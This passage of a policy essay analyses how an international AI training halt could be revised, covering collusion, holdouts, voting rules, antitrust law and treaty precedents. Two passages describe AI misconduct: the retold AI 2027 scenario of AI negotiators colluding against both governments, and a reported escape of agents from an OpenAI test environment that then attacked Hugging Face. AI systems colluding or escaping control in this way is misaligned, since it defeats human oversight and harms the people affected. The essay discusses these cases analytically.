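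A and B could instead exempt themselves from the halt while keeping it for others, which would give them a shared monopoly. The United States and China could do this under the November 2025 draft, since they alone make up its first Council. Scher and colleagues expect these two to draw in nearly all other states, with sanctions if necessary, and to put those states' chips under inspection. If the Council later allowed larger training runs at "approved joint facilities" and approved only its own, the inspectors who had enforced the halt would be protecting a monopoly. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current path creates more.

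A shared monopoly is harder to condemn than a reckless resumption, because two developers under common inspection might be safer than ten without it. C would lose income and influence, but A and B could describe the exemption as a safety measure. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate a slowdown, the state newspaper China Daily voiced a similar suspicion, likening the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before naming its guests.

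Two leaders may also loosen the limits because both want quick gains. Suppose that under a higher cap each country gains 1 point a year for four years, through faster growth and popular new products, and then loses 2 points a year for ten years. Each country loses 16 points overall, but a leader who counts only the four years left in office sees a gain of 4. The losers include later citizens of A and B, and their own government's veto doesn't protect them. *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Oren Perez, adds that voters who expect later governments to abandon a policy are less willing to make sacrifices for it now. The prospect of a selfish revision can therefore weaken a halt before anyone proposes the revision.

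Finally, AI systems may end up deciding the terms. Governments could come to rely on them to draft amendments, check compliance and advise on whether to sign. If the systems on both sides had aims of their own, both governments would formally consent to terms that served neither. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese systems negotiate a treaty to end the arms race and design a joint successor to enforce it. Both governments believe that the successor will serve the treaty, but it is a compromise between the two systems' own aims, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

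Fiction is not evidence that this is likely. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts the closest real case. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But all of them ran on OpenAI's models and were working on the same evaluation. An American and a Chinese negotiator would start from opposed instructions, so collusion between them would be a bigger step.

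### A deal between two signatories

States have jointly revised agreements without the consent of other signatories before. The Treaty of Versailles, which more than two dozen Allied states signed with Germany in 1919, limited the German navy to a few older battleships and some smaller vessels, and banned submarines. In June 1935, Britain and Germany agreed by an exchange of notes that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. Germany's submarine tonnage could reach 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's at first, and could equal it if Germany gave notice. Britain signed this Anglo-German Naval Agreement despite French objections, two months after joining France and Italy at Stresa in opposing German rearmament.

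Germany obtained British approval for a fleet that Versailles had forbidden, and Britain obtained a ceiling on its size. France lost a limit on its most dangerous neighbour, and the deal badly weakened the common front formed at Stresa.

But Britain had a reasonable defence. In March 1935 Hitler had announced conscription, which Versailles also forbade, and German shipyards were already building submarines. If Germany was going to build a large fleet anyway, a ceiling of 35 per cent may have been better for France than no ceiling at all, although it lasted less than four years, until Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. France lost if we compare the deal with the treaty as written, but perhaps not if we compare it with what would probably have happened without the deal. Governments that want to loosen an AI halt will be able to make the same defence whenever the halt looks shaky.

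Article 41 of the Vienna Convention, which was written three decades later, covers such deals. It lets some of the parties to a multilateral treaty change it between themselves if the treaty provides for this. If the treaty neither provides for the change nor forbids it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their obligations, and must not concern a provision essential to the treaty's object and purpose. The states making the change normally have to notify the others of their plan.

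In a halt among three parties, A, B and C, Article 41 would let A and B exchange more inspection data than the treaty required. They could hardly use it to raise the cap for themselves, because C agreed to halt in return for A and B halting too. But Article 41 would help C little if the treaty, like the November draft, let two members revise it for everyone, because C accepted that power when it signed. Article 41 does not protect states that never joined the treaty.

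### When companies agree to slow down

Treaty lawyers presume that a change is legitimate if all the parties consent to it, but competition lawyers treat an agreement among competitors as suspicious in itself, because the competitors' customers bear the cost and have no say.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, including price fixing and bare promises to restrict output, are illegal "per se", whatever their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as an output restriction. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

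Safety is a weak defence for a restriction on competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers whose members refused to compete on price, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous construction. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent the authorities from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

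Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a proposed class action that four subscribers to AI services filed in California on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. One obvious point of dispute is whether public endorsements amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down. But a company can also drop that kind of promise on its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026, so such a slowdown is the least likely to last.

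Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

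The requests for an antitrust exemption made officials and smaller competitors suspect a shared monopoly. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust authorities, as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer goes further and sees competition as a protection. That is hard to reconcile with the view that competition drives companies to take risks, but the two could both be true of different risks, because customers can punish a company for a faulty product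 more easily than for a small chance of catastrophe.

When companies revise a deal, antitrust law gives C some protection if they turn a pause into a cartel, but hardly any if they end the pause too early. Companies that jointly cancelled a slowdown and went back to competing would be removing a restraint of trade, so the authorities would have little reason to object.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption, but several wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Existing guidance is limited. A 2014 statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising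 their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which date from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The more specific tool is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described. Because the letter covers only that plan, companies that changed the terms of a pause would need a new letter, which gives an outsider some influence over revisions. But it is a weak safeguard because customers can still sue, and a department serving a president who dislikes slowdowns might readily approve looser terms and reject stricter ones.

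### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

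None of the signatories promised to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Still, the accord is the closest thing to a halt agreement that the leading American companies have signed together.

The passages of the accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* contain no amendment procedure, notice period or expiry date. They mention change in two places. The companies will meet to set standards and best practices, and the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the promises into law as the technology develops.

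Because the promise is voluntary, a company can simply stop keeping it. In effect, each signatory has a unilateral right to leave, and the group has a joint right to decide what good practice means. The companies could agree at one of their meetings to accept a cheaper audit without anyone else's consent. Outsiders would not easily notice, because the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign, so his company has no formal part in those decisions.

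### Limiting what the parties can change

Drafters could keep the joint right but restrict how A and B use it, for example by putting some provisions beyond amendment. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or abolish the federal system. India's constitution has no such list, but in 1973 its Supreme Court held that Parliament may not amend away the constitution's "basic structure", and the court has since struck down several amendments. Lawyers call amendments that breach such limits "unconstitutional constitutional amendments". Supporters of the limits argue that a power to amend a constitution does not include a power to replace it. Critics reply that judges can use them to overrule elected majorities, and that one generation should not bind all later ones.

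Drafters of a halt might make the rule that limits apply equally to every party unamendable, which would forbid an exemption for the two leaders, A and B. The protection would have to cover itself too, because otherwise A and B could repeal it first and the equal limits afterwards. Someone would also have to enforce it, and courts do not always do so. The constitution of Honduras banned presidents from serving again and forbade amendments to that ban, but in 2015 the Supreme Court set the ban aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. A treaty often has no court, and under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties its parties can end it whenever they all agree.

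A and B could also get around a protected clause by withdrawing together and signing a new agreement without C. Rules that take a departing state's chips would help little, since few coalitions could enforce them against the United States and China at once. An unamendable clause therefore restrains medium-sized parties much better than it restrains the United States and China, the two parties that matter most.

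Physical measures are harder to reverse than legal ones. Verfassungsblog contrasts New York's school rules on music teaching, which a later mayor could easily repeal, with a new conservatorium in the Australian city of Orange, which a later council would find much harder to abolish. For an AI halt, the equivalent physical measure would be permanent rules built into AI chips. But Perez warns that courts and voters find commitments in computer code especially hard to correct, so these commitments most need a means of release.

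Another remedy is to delay changes after the parties agree to them. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next election to the House of Representatives, so voters can react first. A halt agreement could likewise require a second vote, two years after the first, before the cap is loosened. In the earlier example, the risk from two reckless governments would fall from 4 per cent to 1 per cent if each had an even chance of losing office before the second vote.

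The second vote provides most of the protection against collusion. If A and B expect the gains from a collusive revision to last, a two-year wait only postpones them. The delay is also dangerous if an outsider starts to catch up. Drafters could allow an emergency exception, but A and B could use it to collude if they decide what counts as an emergency.

The agreement could also require the parties to publish their reasons and evidence before they vote. Independent researchers might then spot an honest mistake, and C would have something specific to object to. But capable officials can write a plausible justification for almost any change, and some evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as a method that makes training much cheaper.

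Finally, an outside body could judge whether the parties had met relaxation conditions like those Finke compared. This would take the decision about safety away from the governments that stood to gain, provided the body stayed independent. Britain and New Zealand have independent commissions that monitor their governments' climate policies, and a government can weaken them by cutting their budgets or leaving seats empty. Verfassungsblog suggests that doing so would cause a government serious political damage, because the commissions are well respected. Two great powers that funded a treaty body could agree to cut its budget, and neither would have a reason to complain. A fund that the parties paid in full at the start would make this harder.

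### Would two rivals really collude?

Defenders of joint revision can reply that A and B are rivals, and that rivals who distrust each other rarely collude. The payoffs give this some support. Each gets 3.5 from the revision if the looser agreement holds, but only 1 if it breaks down and they race. Each therefore expects to gain only if it thinks the new agreement has more than an 80 per cent chance of holding. If either thinks the chance is lower, it refuses, and C keeps its 3 points.

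Inspections raise the chances that A and B will loosen the cap at C's expense, because the better they can check each other, the more safely they can agree to do it. Their distrust of each other therefore protects C less under a well-verified halt than under a poorly verified one.

There are also historical exceptions. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which had been bitter ideological enemies, secretly agreed to divide Poland and much of eastern Europe between them. Germany attacked the Soviet Union 22 months later, but the two governments had needed to trust each other only until they took what they wanted.

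These famous cases show that enemies can collude, but not that they often do. Joint changes to the nuclear treaties described earlier mostly kept limits in place or tightened them. The superpowers had good reason to do this, since more missiles on both sides would have put both in greater danger. Loosening limits on AI would also offer large profits and faster growth, so the parties to an AI agreement may be more tempted to do it.

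Distrust between A and B protects C fairly well against a joint return to fast development, because each has to worry that the other will get ahead. It protects C much less against a shared monopoly, in which the inspectors stay in place and A and B both keep profiting as long as neither breaks the deal.

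## When one party blocks a needed revision

The safeguards against collusion mostly work by requiring more people to agree to any change. Each addition also gives one more government the power to block a change that the halt needs. A *holdout* is a party that withholds required consent.

Governments hold out for different reasons. Suppose ten governments consider lowering the training cap, and nine of them would each gain 1 point from the change. The tenth may sincerely believe that the change is unnecessary and that it would lose a point, in which case better evidence might persuade it. It may privately expect to gain 1 point too, but refuse until the others hand over 5 of their 9 points. Or it may benefit from the deadlock itself, because its companies train at the limit and get stronger every year that the cap stays unchanged. If this government would lose 12 points from a lower cap, the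 other nine could not compensate it even by giving up their whole gain.

Whatever its motive, a government that blocks a revision will probably say publicly that the evidence does not yet justify a change. Its response to offers is better evidence of its motive. If it drops its scientific objections when the others offer trade concessions, it probably wanted the concessions, though a government with sincere objections may also accept money to cover real costs. If it turns down both an independent review and a generous payment, it most likely wants the deadlock.

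### How quickly consent runs out

Suppose each party independently consents to a sensible change with probability 0.9. If consent must be unanimous, the change passes with probability 0.81 with two parties, 0.35 with ten and 0.04 with thirty. Thirty parties would have an even chance of agreeing only if each consented with probability 0.977. If the rules require consent from at least eight of ten parties, the change passes with probability 0.93, which is higher than when two parties must both agree.

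Real governments do not decide independently, and this often makes unanimity easier to reach. If each government has a 0.9 probability of consenting to a revision, and all of them follow the same scientific report and so consent or refuse together, the revision passes under a unanimity rule with probability 0.9, however many parties there are. If thirty governments vote as three solid blocs that decide independently, the probability is 0.73.

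Strategic behaviour has the opposite effect. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Under unanimity, the agreement needs every voter's consent, so each voter can withhold it to try to get the whole benefit for himself, and the most stubborn voters do best. Each party's 0.9 chance of agreeing therefore probably falls as the rule approaches unanimity. If it fell to 0.8, ten parties would agree only 11 per cent of the time.

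### The two costs of a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a group before knowing which later votes he will win. He expects some harm from decisions that others take against his wishes. This harm falls as the required majority rises, and reaches zero under unanimity, when he can veto anything that hurts him. But a larger required majority also means more time and bargaining for each decision. The increase is slow at first and then steep near unanimity, where the group can no longer replace an unreasonable member with a more willing one. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the decision-making effort, so it varies with the kind of decision. Where an outvoted person could lose a great deal, as when the group redefines property rights, he will want something close to unanimity and accept the delay.

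*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, compares bargaining in small and large groups. When two people bargain, each knows that refusing will cost him his own share of the gain. With three, each is less responsible for the outcome and less sure what the others will do, so he concedes less readily. A rule short of unanimity weakens this effect because no one person's consent is indispensable. Some American cities, for example, let owners of a fifth of the nearby property block an exception to the zoning rules, so a developer needs the consent of 80 per cent, which is much easier to get than the consent of all.

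In the November 2025 draft, the United States and China are the only two members of the Council. This makes bargaining simpler, but if one blocks a revision, no other member's vote can replace its own. Ten parties with an eight-vote rule would pass a sensible change with probability 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the two powers alone, but the two would almost certainly not accept that the other eight could outvote them. If the eight votes had to include both, the probability would drop to 0.78, and any loosening would need the support of at least six other governments. Adding members therefore makes it harder for the two powers to collude and only slightly raises the risk of deadlock, provided the new members have votes but not vetoes.

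Two of Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions fit a halt badly. They assume that the person choosing the rule does not know which side he will be on, but Washington and Beijing know roughly what they would want. They also assume that a veto fully protects its holder, but it protects only against what the group does, not against one member blocking action the group needs to take. Buchanan and Tullock recognise this second problem in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they treat a failure to act together, when everyone could gain, as a cost like any other, and for a halt on AI this cost grows every year.

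### Why a deadlock loosens the cap

A cap on computing power weakens over time even if a veto keeps the number unchanged, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer operations. In the November draft, Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years developers could train a system under a cap of 10²⁴ operations that would have taken nine times as many at the start. They could match DeepSeek-R1, which originally took about four times the cap, after about 15 months. After a little over four years, they could do with 10²² operations what once took 10²⁴, and the draft requires no approval below 10²².

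The erosion also affects places without inspectors. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes secret training at that scale impractical. If the same result took one-ninth as many operations, the chips could achieve it in 81 days.

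The factor of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and newer estimates disagree widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is more relevant to a cap because it compares the estimated capability of models trained with similar amounts of computing power. The gains range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's scale, with a median of about 0.4, so the fastest estimate is 16 times the slowest.

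Some evidence also suggests that the factor of three is too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern techniques from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Even with an allowance for techniques they did not test, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5 times a year. Most of the remaining improvement seems to depend on using more computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more computing power. If future advances follow this pattern, a cap would stop developers from scaling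 up enough to get much of the benefit.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | What a cap of 10²⁴ admits after two years, in operations at the start | Time 16 unmonitored H100s would then need to match an original 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 324 days |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 hours |

The lowest rate is probably too optimistic for a cap of 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large current model, and they studied only the initial training of language models. A run at the cap is much closer to the scale at which they found the larger gains. Progress can also come in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at once. Another such advance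 might leave governments little time to vote.

The draft tries to slow the erosion by banning research on better algorithms. If the ban works, a deadlock over the cap does less damage. But researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and governments would struggle to show each other that they had no secret programmes. Barnett adds that AI systems able to do the research themselves would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

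Blocking a tighter limit therefore loosens the agreement, and the parties may be unable to correct this later. Training a leading model can take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips can run it afterwards, and its files fit on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can easily show that it has deleted every copy. Blocking a looser limit also does harm by delaying medicines and economic growth, but that delay is usually easier to make up.

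### Different majorities for tightening and loosening

Buchanan and Tullock's two costs suggest different majorities for loosening and tightening the agreement. Suppose ten parties consider equal numbers of sound and unsound proposals, and each party independently supports a sound one with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.5. As in the earlier example, a mistaken loosening that ends in catastrophe loses 20 points, and rejecting a sound loosening loses 2. For tightening, suppose that rejecting a necessary cut loses 20 points and adopting an unnecessary one loses 2. The last two columns give the average loss for each pair of one sound and one unsound proposal.

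| Votes required out of ten | Sound proposal passes | Unsound proposal passes | Loss when loosening | Loss when tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | over 0.99 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.35 | under 0.01 | 1.3 | 13.0 |

In this example, seven votes is the best rule for tightening and nine is the best for loosening. Unanimity is slightly too strict even for loosening, and it is by far the worst rule for tightening. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two majorities depends on the belief that a limit that is too loose does much more harm than one that is too tight, not on the exact values. A government that thought the dangers of AI were small would want a larger majority for tightening than for loosening, so negotiators would have to agree roughly on the risk before they could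 settle the voting rule.

### What vetoes have done elsewhere

The best-known example of a harmful veto is the *liberum veto* of Poland-Lithuania. From the mid-17th century, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. The nobles argued that they were all equals, and that outvoting any one of them would imply he counted for less. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no legislation. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures to the veto.

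Russia and Prussia bribed deputies in the Polish Sejm to veto reforms that would have strengthened the country. A state outside an AI agreement, or a company inside it, that wanted the cap to erode would likewise need to win over only the most persuadable government with a veto. The deputies eventually got around the veto by declaring the Sejm a "confederation", which could decide by majority. A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, but two years later another one, under pressure from Russia and Prussia, undid the reform and gave up a large part of the country. Some scholars credit the veto with restraining kings and protecting religious tolerance, as its defenders claimed.

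The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members, decides by consensus. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, but in 1996 India blocked the treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India could still keep the treaty from taking effect, because 44 named countries, including India, must ratify it first. Nearly three decades later, it had not entered into force.

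The Conference has not produced a treaty since. Pakistan has long blocked talks on ending the production of material for nuclear bombs, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock. The objection may well be sincere, but blocking the talks also lets Pakistan keep producing, so its motives are hard to separate. The consensus rule is not the only cause of the deadlock, since several nuclear powers might have refused to sign any treaty the Conference produced.

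The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). More than 30 governments therefore have a veto, much as in the thirty-party case above. Even a successful amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. Governments have instead adapted the treaty in other ways. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA wrote a stricter model inspection agreement, which individual states then chose to sign. A state could avoid the stricter inspections by not signing. Revising an AI halt this way would leave the most worrying party under the original rules.

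The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a better record. Adding a chemical to its list of controlled substances requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Cutting a listed chemical faster requires only an "adjustment", which binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties must try for consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. After adjustments in 1990 and 1992, they had to stop almost entirely by 1996.

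Although the parties to the Montreal Protocol have adopted their adjustments by consensus, the option of a majority vote probably helped, because a holdout knew that the others could go ahead without it. It also helped that manufacturers had substitutes to sell and that in 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' costs, after which China and India joined. AI developers have no safer product of equal value to switch to, so a similar voting rule would face much stronger opposition.

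The closest precedent for making an agreement deliberately hard to loosen is the 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which bans mining. The ban has no expiry date, although people often assume it ends in 2048. The consultative parties, the states that vote on Antarctic affairs, can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048 any of them can call a review conference, where a majority of the parties can adopt a change if that majority includes three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify the change, including every state that was one in 1991. The ban also stays until binding rules on mining are in force.

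The protocol also lets any party give notice of withdrawal if an agreed change has not taken effect within three years, and the party may leave two years after that. The earliest possible exit by this route is therefore 2053. American negotiators obtained this clause after objecting to an earlier draft that would have let one state block a change forever. A five-year wait may suit a continent where nobody is mining, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, a fixed AI cap becomes 243 times looser in that time.

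### Making deadlock less harmful

An AI halt could borrow the ozone rules to make tightening easy and the Antarctic rules to make loosening hard. But if seven of ten parties can impose a cut and nine are needed to undo it, a government may resist even a sensible cut. Drafters could make each cut lapse after a year unless seven parties renew it, though any four parties could then end it by refusing to renew.

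The parties must also be able to tell whether a change tightens or loosens the agreement. The November draft counts either the operations a training run performs or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher. If the parties dropped the first count, a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could perform roughly twice as many operations under the same cap. Because such a change looks technical, the agreement should classify changes by what developers could train afterwards, not by whether the cap's number changes.

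A better remedy may be to change what happens when the parties can't agree. The November draft already does this for training methods by limiting runs above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list, so a deadlock over a new technique keeps it out of those runs. A deadlock over the cap, however, leaves it unchanged, which helps whoever wants it looser. Drafters could instead schedule the cap to fall by a factor of three each year unless the parties voted to stop it, so that a holdout would have to win votes to keep the cap where it was.

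A fixed schedule would be wrong if algorithms improved at a different rate than it assumed. After two years, the cap would be four times tighter than intended if algorithms had improved 1.5-fold a year, and 400 times too loose if they had improved 60-fold a year. Inspectors could correct for this by training a test model each year and recording how many operations it took to reach a set score. The parties would have to choose the test in advance. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one baseline algorithm and nonexistent against another, so a holdout would otherwise argue for whichever baseline suited it.

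Frequent small cuts also weaken a holdout's bargaining position. Buchanan and Tullock observe that stubborn bargainers gain less when each decision is worth less, and they recommend splitting large decisions into small ones. Cutting the cap by 24 per cent every quarter for two years reduces it about ninefold. A government that blocked one of these cuts could demand much less for its consent than if it blocked a single ninefold cut, though it might try to block them all.

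Governments can also delegate routine updates to a technical body, as both 2025 drafts do. This mainly helps when governments have no objection but are slow to act, since a determined holdout on the November draft's Council can still use its veto.

Expiry dates put pressure on every party to agree, but not equally. If the whole halt lapses without a new agreement, the party that would do best in a race has the least to lose by refusing, so the deadline strengthens the party whose refusal the others should fear most. Expiring permissions for large training runs, like the chip rules that need regular renewal, work better because a party that blocked everything would lose its own permissions too.

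Side payments can win over some holdouts. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if bargaining took no time or effort and a change did more good than harm, the winners could always pay the losers enough to make the vote unanimous. Suppose that when the cap is lowered, nine parties gain 1 point each and the tenth loses 3. Any payment between 3 and 9 points would leave everyone at least as well off, but under unanimity the tenth can hold out for nearly 9. If nine votes were enough, the others could lower the cap without its vote, and it would be glad to get 3. The payment would therefore be much smaller under a rule that doesn't require the holdout's consent. It should also follow a formula agreed in advance, like the ozone fund's coverage of costs, so that it does not encourage further threats.

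### When a blocked party leaves

A party that cannot get a revision may leave the agreement, as Japan did in 1934 and the United States did in 2001 after others refused to loosen a limit. Its decision depends on what it wants and on the probability *q* that the blocking party will give way.

The temptation to leave a blocked halt is strongest when an outsider is catching up. In the earlier payoffs, a party gets 0 if it stays and the halt remains blocked, 1 if it leaves and races, and 2 if all parties revise the halt together. If the holdout gives way in time with probability *q*, staying is worth 2*q* on average, so a party should leave if it thinks *q* is below one half. It would have to decide early, because its notice period would use up some of the time it had left.

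A party that wants to loosen the halt because development has become safe has more reason to wait. Even if it expects the holdout never to give way, leaving is better than waiting only if the party's chance of getting ahead is above the two thirds calculated earlier. If the holdout has an even chance of giving way, waiting is worth 4 on average, halfway between the 3 from a blocked halt and the 5 from a joint resumption. Leaving cannot be worth more than 4.

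A party that wants a tighter cap gains little by threatening to leave, because the holdout knows that leaving would start the race the party is trying to prevent. The party could tighten its own limits alone, but it would then fall behind. It therefore has to rely on the voting rule, whereas a party that wants looser limits can use the threat of leaving as leverage. This is a further reason to make tightening easy.

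The parties could adapt the Antarctic way out into a narrower right to leave for the outsider case. They could agree that if seven of the ten voted to respond to an outsider and a holdout stopped the response, any party could leave on short notice. One government could not use this right as a threat, since six others would have to vote with it first. But the parties should not extend the right to ordinary loosening. If they did, seven governments could propose raising the cap, fall short of the nine votes required and leave together, which would reduce the nine-vote rule to a seven-vote one. As with the emergency exceptions, someone other than the parties would have to confirm the emergency.

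## People affected by the agreement who have no vote on changing it

When a rule requires everyone's consent to a revision, "everyone" usually means every government with a vote. Under the November 2025 draft, only the United States and China would have a vote at first, and about a fifth of the world's people live in those two countries. The rest would live in states that had joined the halt without a vote on changing it, or had never joined. American and Chinese citizens would not vote on revisions either, because their governments would consent for them. People not yet born cannot consent, although they may live with the results the longest.

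All of these people could end up like C, the third state that lost 5 points when A and B loosened the cap to gain half a point each. Giving each of them a veto would make deadlock almost certain. Drafters could instead give votes to the people with the strongest claim, or give the others another way to influence the decision.

### Who should count as "all"

Many political philosophers start from the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains its appeal by the intuition that a person would want a say in decisions that significantly affect her life, because otherwise forces she can hardly control will shape it.

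Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. A democracy cannot choose its first electorate by voting, because it must know who may vote before it can hold a vote. Giving a vote to everyone affected does not by itself settle who may vote, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide. If A and B keep their cap, patients waiting for new medicines lose, and if they raise it, people who wanted nothing from AI bear the risk. Goodin concluded that a consistent version of the principle has to count everyone whom any possible decision on any possible question might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

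Critics object that such a principle can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what philosophers wanted it for. This objection is weaker for a decision to end a halt on superintelligence, because if the danger includes human extinction, the decision affects nearly everyone. It is much stronger for routine matters, such as how inspectors should count training operations.

Philosophers also disagree about how much say each person should get. According to *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, some would give everyone an equal chance to take part, and others would make influence proportional to stakes. The proportional version fits better with the idea that democracy adds up people's interests. With equal votes, A and B outvote C by two to one. With votes in proportion to stakes, A and B have 0.5 each and C has 5, so C can block a revision that would have cut the combined payoff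 from 9 to 5. But states would have to report their own stakes, and A could outvote C again by claiming that it stood to gain 10.

Under the rival view, only people who have to obey the rule get a vote. This usually produces a smaller electorate, but it can still include people in other countries. Goodin pointed out that laws also bind foreigners who had no part in making them. American export controls on AI chips, for example, bind foreign companies that use American technology.

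| Group without a vote | Claim if everyone affected should vote | Claim if only those bound should vote |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the halt with no vote on revisions | Yes | Yes |
| States outside the halt | Yes | Only if the members force the limits on them |
| Citizens of the voting states | Yes | Yes, where the limits bind them or their companies |
| Future people | Yes | Only on rules still in force in their lifetimes |

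On either view, members without a vote have a claim to a say, so the November draft is hard to defend on democratic grounds. Scher and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, and they expect the Council to admit other states that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. By that test the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, might get a seat, but Bangladesh would not, however much it stood to lose. An unfair halt may still protect Bangladesh better than a race would. That is a reason to sign the agreement, but Bangladesh would lose this protection if the Council later lifted the halt.

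### Rights that the members cannot take back alone

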